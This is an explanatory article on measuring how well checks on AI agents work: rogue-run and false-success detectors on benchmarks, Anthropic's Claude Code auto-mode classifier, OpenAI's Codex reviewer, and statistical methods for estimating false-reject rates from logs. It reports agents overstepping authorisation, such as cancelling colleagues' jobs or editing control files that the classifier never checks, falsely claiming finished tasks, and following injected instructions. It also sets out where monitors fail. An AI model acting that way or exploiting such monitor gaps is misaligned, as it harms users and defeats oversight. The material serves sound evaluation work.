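The 8.1% is the share of rogue runs in a larger set of 7,935 the researchers assembled. They considered it conservative compared with failure rates in other publications, but they didn't measure it on working agents. The false-reject rate is also uncertain, because it is based on 6 false alarms in 108 runs. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.6% to 11.6%, which would put precision at a 1% base rate between 8% and 27%. OpenAI's o4-mini flagged one clean run and caught 88% of the rogue ones, which implies a precision of about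 49% at a 1% base rate. One more false alarm would have lowered that to 32%.

The rule-based guard has 847 text patterns taken from public security rule sets. It flagged 93 of the rogue runs (86.1%) and 84 of the clean runs (77.8%). Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1.1, so a flag hardly changes the odds that a run is rogue. Precision is 8.9% at a base rate of 8.1% and 1.1% at a base rate of 1%. Another set of rules, covering 23 kinds of forbidden behaviour, flagged 24.1% of rogue runs and 25.0% of clean ones.

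Even the guard's 86.1% sensitivity overstates how well it detects harmful actions. On average, its first flag came five steps before the agent did anything harmful. Only 23% of the rogue runs it flagged had their first flag at the first harmful step or within the next three, about the same as if it had flagged a step at random. Most of its catches were therefore false alarms in runs that later went wrong. Halting the agent at these early flags would prevent the harm, but halting every run would too. If a catch counts only when the first flag comes within those four steps, the guard's sensitivity is 20% and the judge's is 85%.

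Felicia and colleagues also combined the two checks. The patterns screened every step, and the judge reviewed only those with uncertain results. This cut use of the judge by about three quarters, but the combination flagged 44.4% of clean runs and 75.9% of rogue ones, far worse than the judge alone on both counts. A two-stage system removes false alarms only if the second check can overturn the first check's flags, and here the judge did not review the patterns' confident flags.

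A larger comparison on the same benchmark reversed the result. On 639 pairs of rogue and clean runs, the judge flagged 36.4% of the clean runs and the patterns flagged 18.6%. The judge's sensitivity was also lower, at 62%, so its precision at a 1% base rate would be 1.7% instead of 15%. Felicia and colleagues attribute the reversal to the templates used for the clean runs. They had used the same templates while developing the patterns, which plausibly made those runs too easy for the patterns. They also call the runs artificially hard for the judge, but they don't explain why. They trust the smaller set because it uses new templates. That is a reasonable basis for assessing the patterns, but it doesn't show which set of clean runs is closer to those the judge would check in practice.

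### Agents that fail without doing anything alarming

Many agent failures involve no attack or harmful action. The agent may stop too early, or report that it has issued a refund when it hasn't, while the conversation reads well. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied such failures on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves simulated airline and retail customers. Success on τ-bench depends on the final state of the database.

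One monitor records the agent model's internal activations, the numbers it computes just before each action, and measures how far they are from those in known successful runs. A combined version adds tool errors and unusual wording. Its precision was 97.8% at a threshold that let it flag 10% of successful runs, and most other settings gave between 97% and 99%. But 144 of the 165 runs in this test were failures, so flagging every run would have given a precision of 87%.

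Naagarajan and Streif restate their result at more realistic failure rates. With the threshold set to flag 10% of successful runs, the combined monitor catches 63.2% of failures, so its precision is 25% if 5% of runs fail and 6% if 1% do. A stricter threshold, which flags 5% of successful runs, gives 38% and 10%. They conclude that the monitor should be used to rank runs for human review, not to replace that review. The test included only 21 successful runs, so the 10% and 5% rates correspond to two false alarms and one.

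Naagarajan and Streif's test of a model judge shows that a high share of failures can make a poor judge look accurate. They asked Mistral-Small-24B to score 660 runs from 0 to 100 for whether the agent had failed. It gave 640 of them a score of 100 and the other 20 a score of 0. Since 596 of the runs were failures, the judge had a sensitivity of 97% and a precision of 90%. But it also flagged all 64 successful runs, a false-reject rate of 100%, and the 20 runs it passed were all failures. Naagarajan and Streif then scored the runs by the probability the judge gave to its failure verdict, but the AUROC was 0.433, no better than chance. The number of steps in each run had an AUROC of 0.716, and the internal activations had 0.787.

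The task was difficult for the judge because it had the transcript but no task specification or database access, and because a successful run on this benchmark can end with the same polite hand-off to a human as a failed one. The test also covered only one judge model with one prompt.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) tested a wider range of judges on false successes, in which an agent claims to have finished but the database shows otherwise. It used five models and five prompts on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and also tried giving judges the full task specification. No combination had an AUROC above 0.65 for separating false successes from real ones. Judges rated runs with confident language much more favorably, regardless of the outcome. The best result, 0.640, came from Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it couldn't read the agent's last message. With the message, the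 same model scored 0.576. All five models are from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better, but they still couldn't confirm a refund without access to the database.

Classifiers that counted words and word pairs in the runs did considerably better, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 on tasks absent from the training data. Advani labelled the failures by searching the agent's closing message for phrases such as "successfully", so a classifier could have just learned to look for those phrases. He therefore trained one on everything except the closing message. It still had an AUROC of 0.924 on a random split of the data, compared with 0.934 for one that used only the closing message.

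He reports an even higher AUROC of 0.953 on AppWorld, a benchmark of coding agents that use personal apps. That score measures how well false successes can be separated from failures that the agent admits in a status field, which an operator can find by reading the field. Operators need to tell false successes from real ones, and the score doesn't measure this because the AppWorld data in this test contained no real successes.

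### Comparing checks at the same review budget

Companies often start with the number of runs their reviewers have time for. Advani therefore ranked the τ²-bench runs by suspicion and compared a word-count classifier with the best judge when reviewers open only the top 5%, 10% or 20%.

| Share of runs reviewed | Classifier sensitivity | Classifier precision | Judge sensitivity | Judge precision |
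|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | 72% | 6% | 56% |
| 10% | 72% | 50% | 13% | 58% |
| 20% | 89% | 31% | 25% | 55% |

The two halves of the table can't come from the same mix of runs, because their base rates differ. Multiplying the share of runs reviewed by precision gives the share of all runs that are caught errors, and dividing that by sensitivity gives the base rate. At the 10% budget, this is 7% for the classifier and about 45% for the judge. Advani tested the judges on a smaller set with nearly equal numbers of false and real successes. This difference in base rates complicates the comparison in the table, where the judge seems to miss far more errors but to have better precision at the two larger budgets.

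The 45% error rate in the judge's runs affects both its sensitivity and its precision. A reviewer who opens 10% of those runs can't find more than 22% of the errors, even with a perfect ranking, so a sensitivity of 13% is better than it looks. The precision of 58% is less impressive, because picking runs at random would give 45%. At the judge's 10% threshold, the table implies a false-reject rate of about 7.6% and a likelihood ratio of 1.7. At the classifier's base rate of 7%, only about 11% of the judge's flags would be true, against 50% for the classifier. If reviewers again opened 10% of runs, the judge would find roughly 16% of the false successes. Even at the same base rate, then, the classifier finds between four and five times as many errors on these data for the same review effort.

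The classifier takes about a millisecond per run, compared with about four seconds for the judge. But unlike the judge, it needs labelled examples of false success from similar tasks.

Reviewing a fixed share of runs also stops making sense as errors get rarer. If 1% of runs are wrong and reviewers open 10%, at least 90% of the runs they open will be correct, whichever check ranks them.

### Which results carry over to a working agent

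A benchmark can establish a check's operating point on the kinds of run it contains. StepShield's main test rules out the 847 patterns for runs like those it contains, because a check with a likelihood ratio of 1.1 isn't useful at any base rate. Operating points also make it possible to compare checks from different experiments, so the table below uses each check's reported error rates to calculate its precision at a base rate of 1%.

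| Check and test data | Sensitivity | False-reject rate | Wrong runs in test data | Precision on test data | Precision at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, AgentDrift | 77.1% | 19.2% | 50% | 80% | 3.9% |
| Neural network on tool calls, AgentDrift | 68.2% | 4.5% | 50% | 94% | 13% |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama, AgentDojo | 90.0% | 17.3% | 85% | 97% | 5.0% |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude, AgentDojo | 88.3% | 3.8% | 85% | 99% | 19% |
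| GPT-4.1-mini judge, StepShield | 95.4% | 5.6% | 50% | 94% | 15% |
| 847 patterns, StepShield | 86.1% | 77.8% | 50% | 53% | 1.1% |
| Combined monitor, τ-bench | 63.2% | 10% | 87% | 98% | 6% |
| Word-count classifier, τ²-bench | 72% | 5.4% | 7% | 50% | 12% |

The word-count classifier has the lowest precision on its own test data but ranks fourth at a 1% base rate. It looked weak mainly because only 7% of its test runs were wrong. The combined monitor looked nearly perfect on τ-bench because 87% of the runs in that test were wrong.

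The last column assumes that 1% of runs are wrong, just as StepShield assumed 8.1%, so it isn't a forecast for any company's agent. No benchmark can supply the true figure, because its builders decide how many wrong runs to include. They also decide what the correct runs look like, which affects the false-reject rate. The GPT-4.1-mini judge had a false-reject rate of 5.6% on one set of clean runs and 36.4% on another set in the same benchmark.

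The false-alarm rate also depends on the length of the run. StepShield's runs average 12.7 steps, so if an agent takes 200 steps per run, the judge would probably flag far more than 5.6% of its faultless runs. To find out how often the judge would interrupt such an agent, its operators would have to run the judge on the agent's own logs and have someone review the flags.

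## What deployed checks report

Some companies have published figures for checks on agents that people use for real work. These figures avoid two of the problems with benchmarks, because nobody chose the share of wrong steps or wrote the correct steps from a template. But real steps don't come with labels, so each company had to decide which ones to count as wrong.

The most detailed figures are for auto mode, a Claude Code setting in which a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions for the user. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs a command or changes a file. Users accepted 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and Anthropic worried that people had stopped paying attention to what they approved.

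### Which actions the classifier judges

Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code automatically allows tools that can't change anything, such as file reading and code search, along with actions that match a narrow rule the user has set. It also allows edits to files inside the project folder, because programmers can review them later through version control. The classifier judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project.

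The classifier is a language model with written instructions (Claude Sonnet 4.6, when Anthropic published its first figures). It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't use them to get a bad action approved, and removed the tool output because it may contain an attacker's instructions. But if the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never named that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it.

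Its first stage answers only yes or no and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, the second stage reviews the same material, reasons step by step and makes the final decision. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system escalates to the user. A false alarm therefore usually makes the agent retry once, rather than halting it as in the earlier example of a 200-step run.

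### Auto mode's error rates

Anthropic measured the false-reject rate on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured misses on 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent went beyond what the user authorised, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The last three rows below follow from the first two.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False-reject rate, real calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
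| Misses, real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses, synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| Likelihood ratio | 11 | 207 |
| Break-even base rate | 8.3% | 0.5% |
| Precision at an assumed 0.1% base rate | 1.1% | 17% |

At a base rate of 0.1%, 10 of every 10,000 judged actions are dangerous. The first stage alone would block about 9 of them along with 849 harmless ones. Both stages together would block about 8 dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. The second stage removes about 95% of the first stage's false alarms, but it also lets through about 11% of the dangerous actions the first stage caught.

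Anthropic gives no base rate, so the 0.1% is only an illustration. With the same error rates, precision would be 68% if 1% of actions were dangerous and 2% if 0.01% were.

Anthropic also doesn't explain how it established that the real calls were harmless. If it assumed they were, then 0.4% is the share of all calls that the classifier blocked, and some of those 40 blocks may have been correct. At a base rate of 0.1%, about 8 of them would be, which puts precision at 21% instead of 17%. Anthropic doesn't specify whether the 10,000 calls included file reads and project edits, which Claude Code allows automatically, and this could matter more. If they made up half of the sample, the false-reject rate on the calls the classifier judged would be 0.8%.

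The 17% miss rate comes from nine misses in only 52 cases, so its 95% interval runs from 9% to 30%. This uncertainty hardly affects precision, which stays between 15% and 19% at a 0.1% base rate, but the number of dangerous actions that get through could be half of what the 17% figure suggests or nearly double. The first stage's 6.6% miss rate doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases, since three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. It may be an average over repeated tests, but Anthropic doesn't explain it.

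The way Anthropic found the 52 actions is probably a bigger problem than the small sample size. In each case, an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set contains only dangerous actions that somebody noticed. The classifier may well miss more of the actions that look harmless to people, and if so, the true miss rate is above 17%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the code's shared history.

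### The classifier against human approval

Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026, and by version 2.1.283 it was the built-in starting mode on every plan in the terminal and the VS Code editor, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) justifies the change on the grounds that people are worse than the classifier at deciding which actions to allow. Users by then approved 97% of permission prompts. They rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they do object when a request seems worth reading.

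Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was about. They rejected the command 143 times, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved. The testers rejected only 6 that auto mode allowed, so adding human review to auto mode would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943.

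The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts. People may therefore review less reliably the more routine decisions a check passes to them.

The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own code at risk, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. Every planted command was dangerous, so the experiment couldn't measure false alarms, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Real users reject 3% of prompts, which allows a rough comparison with auto mode. If nearly all of the rejected prompts were harmless and real users are about as alert as the testers, a human rejection has a likelihood ratio of about 4.5. Auto mode's ratio is about 207, based on Anthropic's earlier figures. Users may reject a harmless command because they have changed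 their minds, so the 4.5 is only a rough estimate, but the gap between the two ratios is very large.

Anthropic also compared real sessions with manual approval to real sessions in auto mode, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session for harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the tester study, because users chose their own mode and the comparison covers only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag harmless sessions more readily in auto mode, the percentage of flagged sessions with harm would be lower there even if auto mode prevented none.

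In a third test, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about the user's environment, such as whether a code repository was public. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Across all the attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic did not publish a new false-reject rate with these results. The earlier rate of 0.4% may be out of date, because a classifier that catches more attacks may also block more harmless actions.

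A fourth test shows how a low base rate can hide a check's contribution. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 attacks ten times each, using instructions hidden in web pages and other content. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. With auto mode off, an average of 0.09% succeeded, or about two in 2,160 if each of the three models faced all 720. The models ignored nearly every attack by themselves, so the classifier had almost nothing left to catch. The comparison was more informative for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where 19.0% of attacks succeeded when the model ran without restrictions and 5.8% succeeded when OpenAI's own reviewing system was on.

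Companies that use auto mode have published much less. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto included a denial, and calls this evidence that the classifier "is doing real work". The denials could equally all be false alarms. If false alarms were independent, a classifier that blocked 0.4% of harmless calls and never caught a dangerous one would produce a denial in 10% of sessions with about 26 judged calls each.

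### A stress test with very different results

In an independent study, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) got far worse results from the same check. They gave Claude Code 128 requests to delete old code branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or delete stored files. The requests varied in how vague they were, how many items they might cover and how much damage a mistake could do. For instance, a user might ask the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a cluster where a colleague has a job with a very similar name. A written policy defined which items the user had authorised.

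The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of them affected items outside the user's authorisation. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142, a miss rate of 81%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 authorised actions, a false-reject rate of 19.8%.

| Task | Unauthorised, blocked | Unauthorised, allowed | Authorised, blocked | Authorised, allowed | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
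| Cancel jobs | 15 | 17 | 6 | 51 | 4.5 |
| Delete branches | 5 | 17 | 2 | 8 | 1.1 |
| Restart services | 1 | 3 | 13 | 27 | 0.8 |
| Delete stored files | 6 | 78 | 1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| All | 27 | 115 | 22 | 89 | 0.96 |

Overall, a block was no evidence that an action was unauthorised. Of the blocked actions, 55% were unauthorised, compared with 56% of all actions. Auto mode did have some ability to tell the two apart when the agent cancelled jobs, but the total hides this. (Some of the other ratios depend on just four authorised or four unauthorised actions, so they could easily be wrong.)

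Auto mode's sensitivity and false-reject rate must both have changed with the kind of action it was checking, because a high base rate can't explain the gap between these results and Anthropic's. If its likelihood ratio had still been 207, more than 99% of its blocks in this test would have been correct.

The exemption for project files explains part of the difference. In 93 of the 253 actions, the agent edited a file directly, often because it couldn't find the program normally used for the task. The test environment kept its lists of jobs, services and stored objects in files inside the project folder, so the agent could, for example, remove a colleague's job by deleting a line from a file. The classifier never checked these edits, and 51 of them were unauthorised. Version control is a reasonable safeguard for source code but a much weaker one for a file that controls live jobs.

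On the 160 actions that the classifier did judge, it still missed 70% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 32% of the authorised ones. These cases are hard because the right and wrong targets look almost the same, and the classifier doesn't receive the tool output that would show who owns which job. Ji and colleagues found that the classifier often caught commands affecting many items at once but rarely flagged a precise command against one wrong item. It also blocked 34.8% of authorised actions on production systems, compared with 9.2% on lower-risk targets.

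Some of the disagreement is about what counts as an error. Anthropic wants the classifier to block an agent that responds to "cancel my job" by guessing which job the user means, because the guess could be wrong. In the benchmark, the same action is correct if the guess is right, so blocking it counts as a false alarm. The agent also sometimes retried a blocked command, and Ji and colleagues counted each attempt separately, which adds to the disagreement.

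The labels seem fairly reliable. A language model applied the written policy to each action, and a human reviewer agreed with it on 44 of 50 sampled actions. Reversing all six disputed labels would change the overall miss rate by less than 1.5 percentage points. But the test covers one agent model and four artificial settings in April 2026, and Anthropic has changed the classifier since then.

Ji and colleagues call their test a stress test and don't think it contradicts Anthropic's 17%. That seems right for ordinary coding, where most requests don't have a wrong target that looks almost identical to the right one. A company whose agents restart production services on vague instructions should give the stress test more weight than the 0.4%, since auto mode blocked 13 of the 40 authorised restarts.

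In another outside test, *Ajar* (2026) compares several defences for agents. It had to test auto mode inside Claude Code because Anthropic hasn't released its source. To get the agent to propose each action, the testers put an instruction to take that action in the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions to the model. When they put the same instruction in the user's message instead, auto mode allowed every action. This fits a design in which the user's request counts as permission, but it means that testers can drastically change the measured error rates by moving one instruction.

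### OpenAI's reviewer for Codex

OpenAI has a similar check, called Auto-review, for its coding agent Codex. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files and edit a chosen folder but has no network access by default. When Codex requests an action outside the sandbox, a second model decides whether to allow it.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Codex took 9,280 of them within the sandbox without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. The denial rate is 1% of reviewed actions or 0.07% of all actions, a 14-fold difference in apparent friction.

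The snapshot doesn't show how many of the seven denied actions were dangerous, so precision can't be calculated from it. The safer alternatives don't show that the denials were correct, because an agent can often find another route after a mistaken denial too.

In a separate measurement on real sessions from March 2026, the reviewer approved 99.1% of the sandbox-exit requests that users had approved. The other 0.9% is a false-reject rate only if the users were right to approve those requests. Some of the rejections may have been correct, given that testers in Anthropic's study approved 86% of plainly dangerous commands.

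OpenAI's sensitivity figures come from synthetic cases, because its real traffic contains too few dangerous actions. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of actions that followed an attacker's planted instructions to run code, leak secrets or upload files. The second figure depends on which actions count as dangerous. It falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, though Trębacz and colleagues say most of the additional misses were too minor to deny.

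Dividing the 90.3% sensitivity by the 0.9% false-reject rate gives a likelihood ratio of about 100 and a break-even base rate of about 1%. This estimate is rough because the sensitivity comes from invented cases and the false-reject rate from real ones. It also applies only to actions at the edge of the sandbox, since the reviewer can't detect harm that Codex does inside the sandbox.

A separate OpenAI check reviews all code changes at the company. OpenAI accepted modestly lower recall to get better precision, reasoning that people bypass a system that is slow or noisy.

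### A gate that flagged nothing

A check can have no false alarms because it never reacts to the errors people care about. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders, configured for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of 100 conversations, the agent's automatic gate flagged none, while human review confirmed 23 distinct defects. Since the gate caught 0 of 23, its true sensitivity to such defects could be at most about 14%. Its false-reject rate in the batch was 0%, and its precision is undefined because it flagged nothing.

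The agent had a language-model judge, which wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125 of a set of 220 conversations. But the judge could score conversations only on intent, brand voice and personalisation. Of 114 notes about order confirmation or the contents of the cart, 113 went under brand voice. The developers hadn't connected the scores to the gate, which failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a coded assertion.

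Many of the defects involved several messages. In one scenario, a customer asks what is in the cart, mentions a dairy allergy and then tells the agent to confirm the order anyway. To handle this safely, the agent has to check whether the items the customer chose earlier contain dairy. A judge that looks mainly at the tone of the last reply is unlikely to catch a mistake here.

Zhang and colleagues generated these conversations with a program that favoured difficult scenarios, so the number of defects doesn't show how often real customers run into them. The human count may also be too low. In a sample of 80 conversations, one reviewer found defects in 15 and another in 9. Seven of their eight disagreements involved real defects that one of them had missed.

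The operators would have seen a 0% failure rate whether or not the agent was flawless. They could have discovered the problem by planting a few known defects and checking whether the gate caught them, as Anthropic did with the planted commands.

### Comparing production figures with benchmarks

Much of the gap between auto mode's false-reject rate of 0.4% and the much higher rates in the benchmark results comes from the unit of counting. Auto mode's rate is per action, while the 5.6% for StepShield's GPT-4.1-mini judge is per run, and the average run has 12.7 steps. If false alarms were independent, a check with a false-reject rate of 0.4% per step would flag about 5% of runs that long, which is close to the judge's 5.6%.

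Converting to per-run rates doesn't resolve the conflict with the stress test. A false-alarm rate of 19.8% per action would produce at least one false alarm in about 94% of correct 12.7-step runs. But the authorised actions in that test, like the clean runs in StepShield's larger set, were unusually hard for the check to approve. Production figures better predict how often a check will interrupt ordinary work, if that work resembles work at the company that reported them. Anthropic's 10,000 calls all came from employees of an AI company, who may phrase requests more precisely than most people. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it was extending auto mode to most of its Claude apps, but its published error rates cover only Claude Code.

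Production figures are much less reliable for sensitivity. To measure it, Anthropic used dangerous actions that somebody had noticed or planted, and OpenAI used synthetic ones. Benchmarks have the same weakness, but they let researchers test several checks on the same cases.

Neither company has published the precision of its check in real use, although that is the easiest missing number to get. A false-reject rate of 0.4% on 10,000 calls means about 40 blocked actions, which one engineer could probably review in a day. Finding the dangerous actions among the 9,960 that passed would take far longer.

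## Estimating the false-reject rate from logged runs

A company can estimate a check's false-reject rate from its own agent's logs with relatively few labels. When errors are rare, nearly all flags are false alarms, so the share of steps the check flags is already close to the false-reject rate. Labelling a few hundred flags as real errors or false alarms corrects for most of the remaining difference. Sensitivity is much harder to estimate because it also depends on how many errors the check missed.

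### What the log should contain

The log needs a row for every step, including the steps that the check passed, because a log of flags alone has no denominator. Each row should have these fields:

| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Raw score | Recomputing the error rates at other thresholds |
| Verdict and reason | Separating real findings from crashes and timeouts |
| Versions of the check, its instructions and the agent's model | Keeping apart periods with different error rates |
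| Task type | Estimating rates for each kind of work |
| Run identifier | Grouping steps that aren't independent |
| First attempt or retry | Counting a repeated step only once |
| Input that the check received | Letting a reviewer judge the same step later |
| Probability of selection for review | Weighting the labels |

A log that records verdicts without reasons can be misleading. In an earlier set of 381 conversations with the coffee-ordering agent, Zhang and colleagues found that the gate had failed 121, all because the agent returned no response. With only the verdicts, the log would have shown a 32% flag rate, and the gate would have appeared to be working properly.

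The retry field matters because agents often resubmit a step after a block. If the check blocks an agent's harmless command four times in a row, it has made one mistake, but the log contains four false alarms. First attempts are the better basis for the false-reject rate, while the total is useful for estimating the reviewers' workload. The log should also include steps that skip the check, such as the project-file edits that Claude Code allows automatically, with a marker that excludes them from the rate.

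### Blocked steps hide their outcomes

Outcome records can reveal a check's misses but not its false rejects. If the check lets the ledger agent pay an invoice, we usually learn whether the payment was right, because the accounts reconcile or the supplier complains. If the check blocks the payment, no bank statement will show whether it would have been right.

An accountant can still look up the invoice behind a blocked payment and give an opinion on whether the payment was correct. This works well when the documents are enough to decide, but less well when the answer depends on later events. A block also changes the rest of the run, so nobody can see whether the agent would have noticed and corrected the mistake two steps later.

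Shadow mode avoids the problem. The check runs on every step and the system logs its verdict, but the agent carries on regardless, so every step has an outcome. Shadow mode is most suitable for the weeks before a check goes live, because it doesn't prevent any harmful steps. It also can't show how the agent behaves after a block. Once the check is live, the agent may rephrase commands or take other routes, and the false-reject rate on those steps could be different.

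For a live check, the alternative is random pass-through, where the system lets a small random share of flagged steps go ahead and records what happens. With 6,000 flags a month and a pass-through rate of 5%, about 300 steps would go ahead each month. If 8% of flags are true, about 24 of them would be real errors, so pass-through is only sensible for steps that do little harm and are easy to undo, such as drafting an entry that nobody has posted yet.

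Flagged payments and deletions would never be let through, so the results don't apply to them. A reviewer has to label a sample of those flags instead. A random number generator should choose which eligible steps to let through. If operators choose, they will pick the flags that look harmless, and the check will seem to raise more false alarms than it does.

### From the flag rate to the false-reject rate

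Write r for the flag rate, meaning the share of all steps that the check flags, and P for precision. The share of all steps that are both flagged and correct is r × (1 − P). The share of all steps that are correct is 1 − π. The false-reject rate is the first of these divided by the second:

F = r × (1 − P) / (1 − π)

The log gives the flag rate, and labels on flagged steps give the precision. Only the base rate, π, depends on the steps that the check passed, and it has little effect on the false-reject rate, F, when errors are rare. If π is between 0 and 1%, the denominator, 1 − π, is between 1 and 0.99, so not knowing π shifts the estimate of F by at most about 1% of its value. For example, an estimate of 2.76% at π = 0 becomes 2.79% at π = 1%.

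Even without labels, the flag rate r is an upper limit on F if the check flags wrong steps at least as often as correct ones, because r is a weighted average of S and F and so can't be lower than the smaller of the two.

Sensitivity has a similar formula. Write M for the share of passed steps that are wrong. Then

S = rP / (rP + (1 − r)M)

Here M multiplies 1 − r, which is nearly the whole log, so a tiny error in M can change the sensitivity a lot.

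### A worked example

Suppose a log has 200,000 steps, all first attempts, and the check flagged 6,000 of them. The team draws 300 flagged steps and 1,000 passed steps at random, and a reviewer labels them without seeing the check's verdicts. In these samples, 24 flagged steps and one passed step are wrong. The team then scales the counts from each sample up to the size of its group.

| | Steps in log | Labelled | Found wrong | Estimated wrong | Estimated correct |
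|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6,000 | 300 | 24 | 480 | 5,520 |
| Passed | 194,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 194 | 193,806 |
| Total | 200,000 | 1,300 | 25 | 674 | 199,326 |

The base rate is 674 / 200,000, or 0.34%, and precision is 8%. The false-reject rate is 5,520 / 199,326, or about 2.8%. Sensitivity is 480 / 674, or about 71%.

The false-reject rate is estimated more reliably than sensitivity. With one error in 1,000 passed steps, the 95% interval for the true share runs from about 0.0025% to 0.56%, or from 5 to about 1,080 missed errors in a group of 194,000. Sensitivity could therefore be anywhere from 31% to 99%, even before allowing for uncertainty in the flagged sample. Over the same range of missed errors, the false-reject rate changes only from 2.77% to 2.78%. Its main uncertainty comes from the flagged sample, where the 95% interval for precision is about 5% to 12%. That puts the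 false-reject rate between roughly 2.7% and 2.9%.

A team that only wants the false-reject rate could have skipped the 1,000 passed steps. If it had assumed that the check missed no errors, it would have estimated the rate as 5,520 / 200,000, or 2.76%. But the team would not know whether the check catches most errors or hardly any.

### Verification bias

Suppose an analyst ignores how the team chose the steps and puts all 1,300 labels into one table. The check flagged 24 of the 25 wrong steps, so its sensitivity seems to be 96%. It also flagged 276 of the 1,275 correct steps, so its false-reject rate seems to be 22%, which is nearly eight times too high.

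This happens because flagged steps make up 23% of the labels but only 3% of the log. Labelling only flagged steps would be even worse, because every step in the table, wrong or correct, would be flagged, and both rates would come out at 100%.

Medical researchers call this verification bias. Doctors rarely order a biopsy for a patient whose scan looks normal, so the patients with a confirmed diagnosis are mostly those who tested positive. As *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* explains, verifying only positive results makes sensitivity look too high and specificity too low. Begg and Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. For a check with two verdicts, their correction is equivalent to the scaling in the worked example.

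Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, show how much the correction can change these estimates. In their example, 500 people have a scan. Of the 100 with abnormal results, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal results, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. The biopsied patients alone give a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 58%. Scaling each group's biopsy results up to the whole group gives a sensitivity of 57% and a specificity of 91%.

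Their main argument, though, is that a few biopsy results can change the corrected sensitivity a lot. If the 40 biopsies had found two cancers instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would have been 77%, and with one cancer, 87%. They also describe a published study of a cervical cancer test that found no false negatives and reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. A single false negative would have reduced that figure to 70%.

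Cronin and Vickers then simulated screening 5,000 people, 10% of whom had the disease, with a test whose true AUROC was 0.750. When 10% of people had their diagnosis verified, mostly those with high test results, 95% of the corrected estimates fell between 0.577 and 0.860. A study of 100 fully verified patients would have been about as precise. The correction removes the bias on average, but it can't add information about missed cases among the people who weren't verified.

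This bias does not affect precision if labelling depends only on the verdict. In the combined table of 1,300 labels, precision is still 24 / 300, or 8%. But *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* warns that predictive values are also affected when doctors choose whom to verify partly on other information about the patient. Similarly, if reviewers opened the flags that looked most alarming, they would find a higher proportion of real errors than in a random sample, and the team would underestimate its false-reject rate.

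A related mistake is to use different reference standards for the two groups. An accountant might review the flagged entries while an automatic comparison with the bank statement labels the passed ones. The comparison doesn't detect an expense in the wrong category, so the check's misses look rarer than they are.

### Weighting by the chance of selection

The scaling in the worked example is a simple case of inverse-probability weighting. Each labelled step counts as 1 divided by its probability of selection. The team labelled 300 of 6,000 flagged steps, so each had a 5% chance and counts as 20 steps. Each labelled passed step had a chance of 1,000 in 194,000 and counts as 194. The false-reject rate is then

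F = (total weight of correct flagged steps) / (total weight of correct steps)

which gives (276 × 20) / (276 × 20 + 999 × 194), or 2.8% again.

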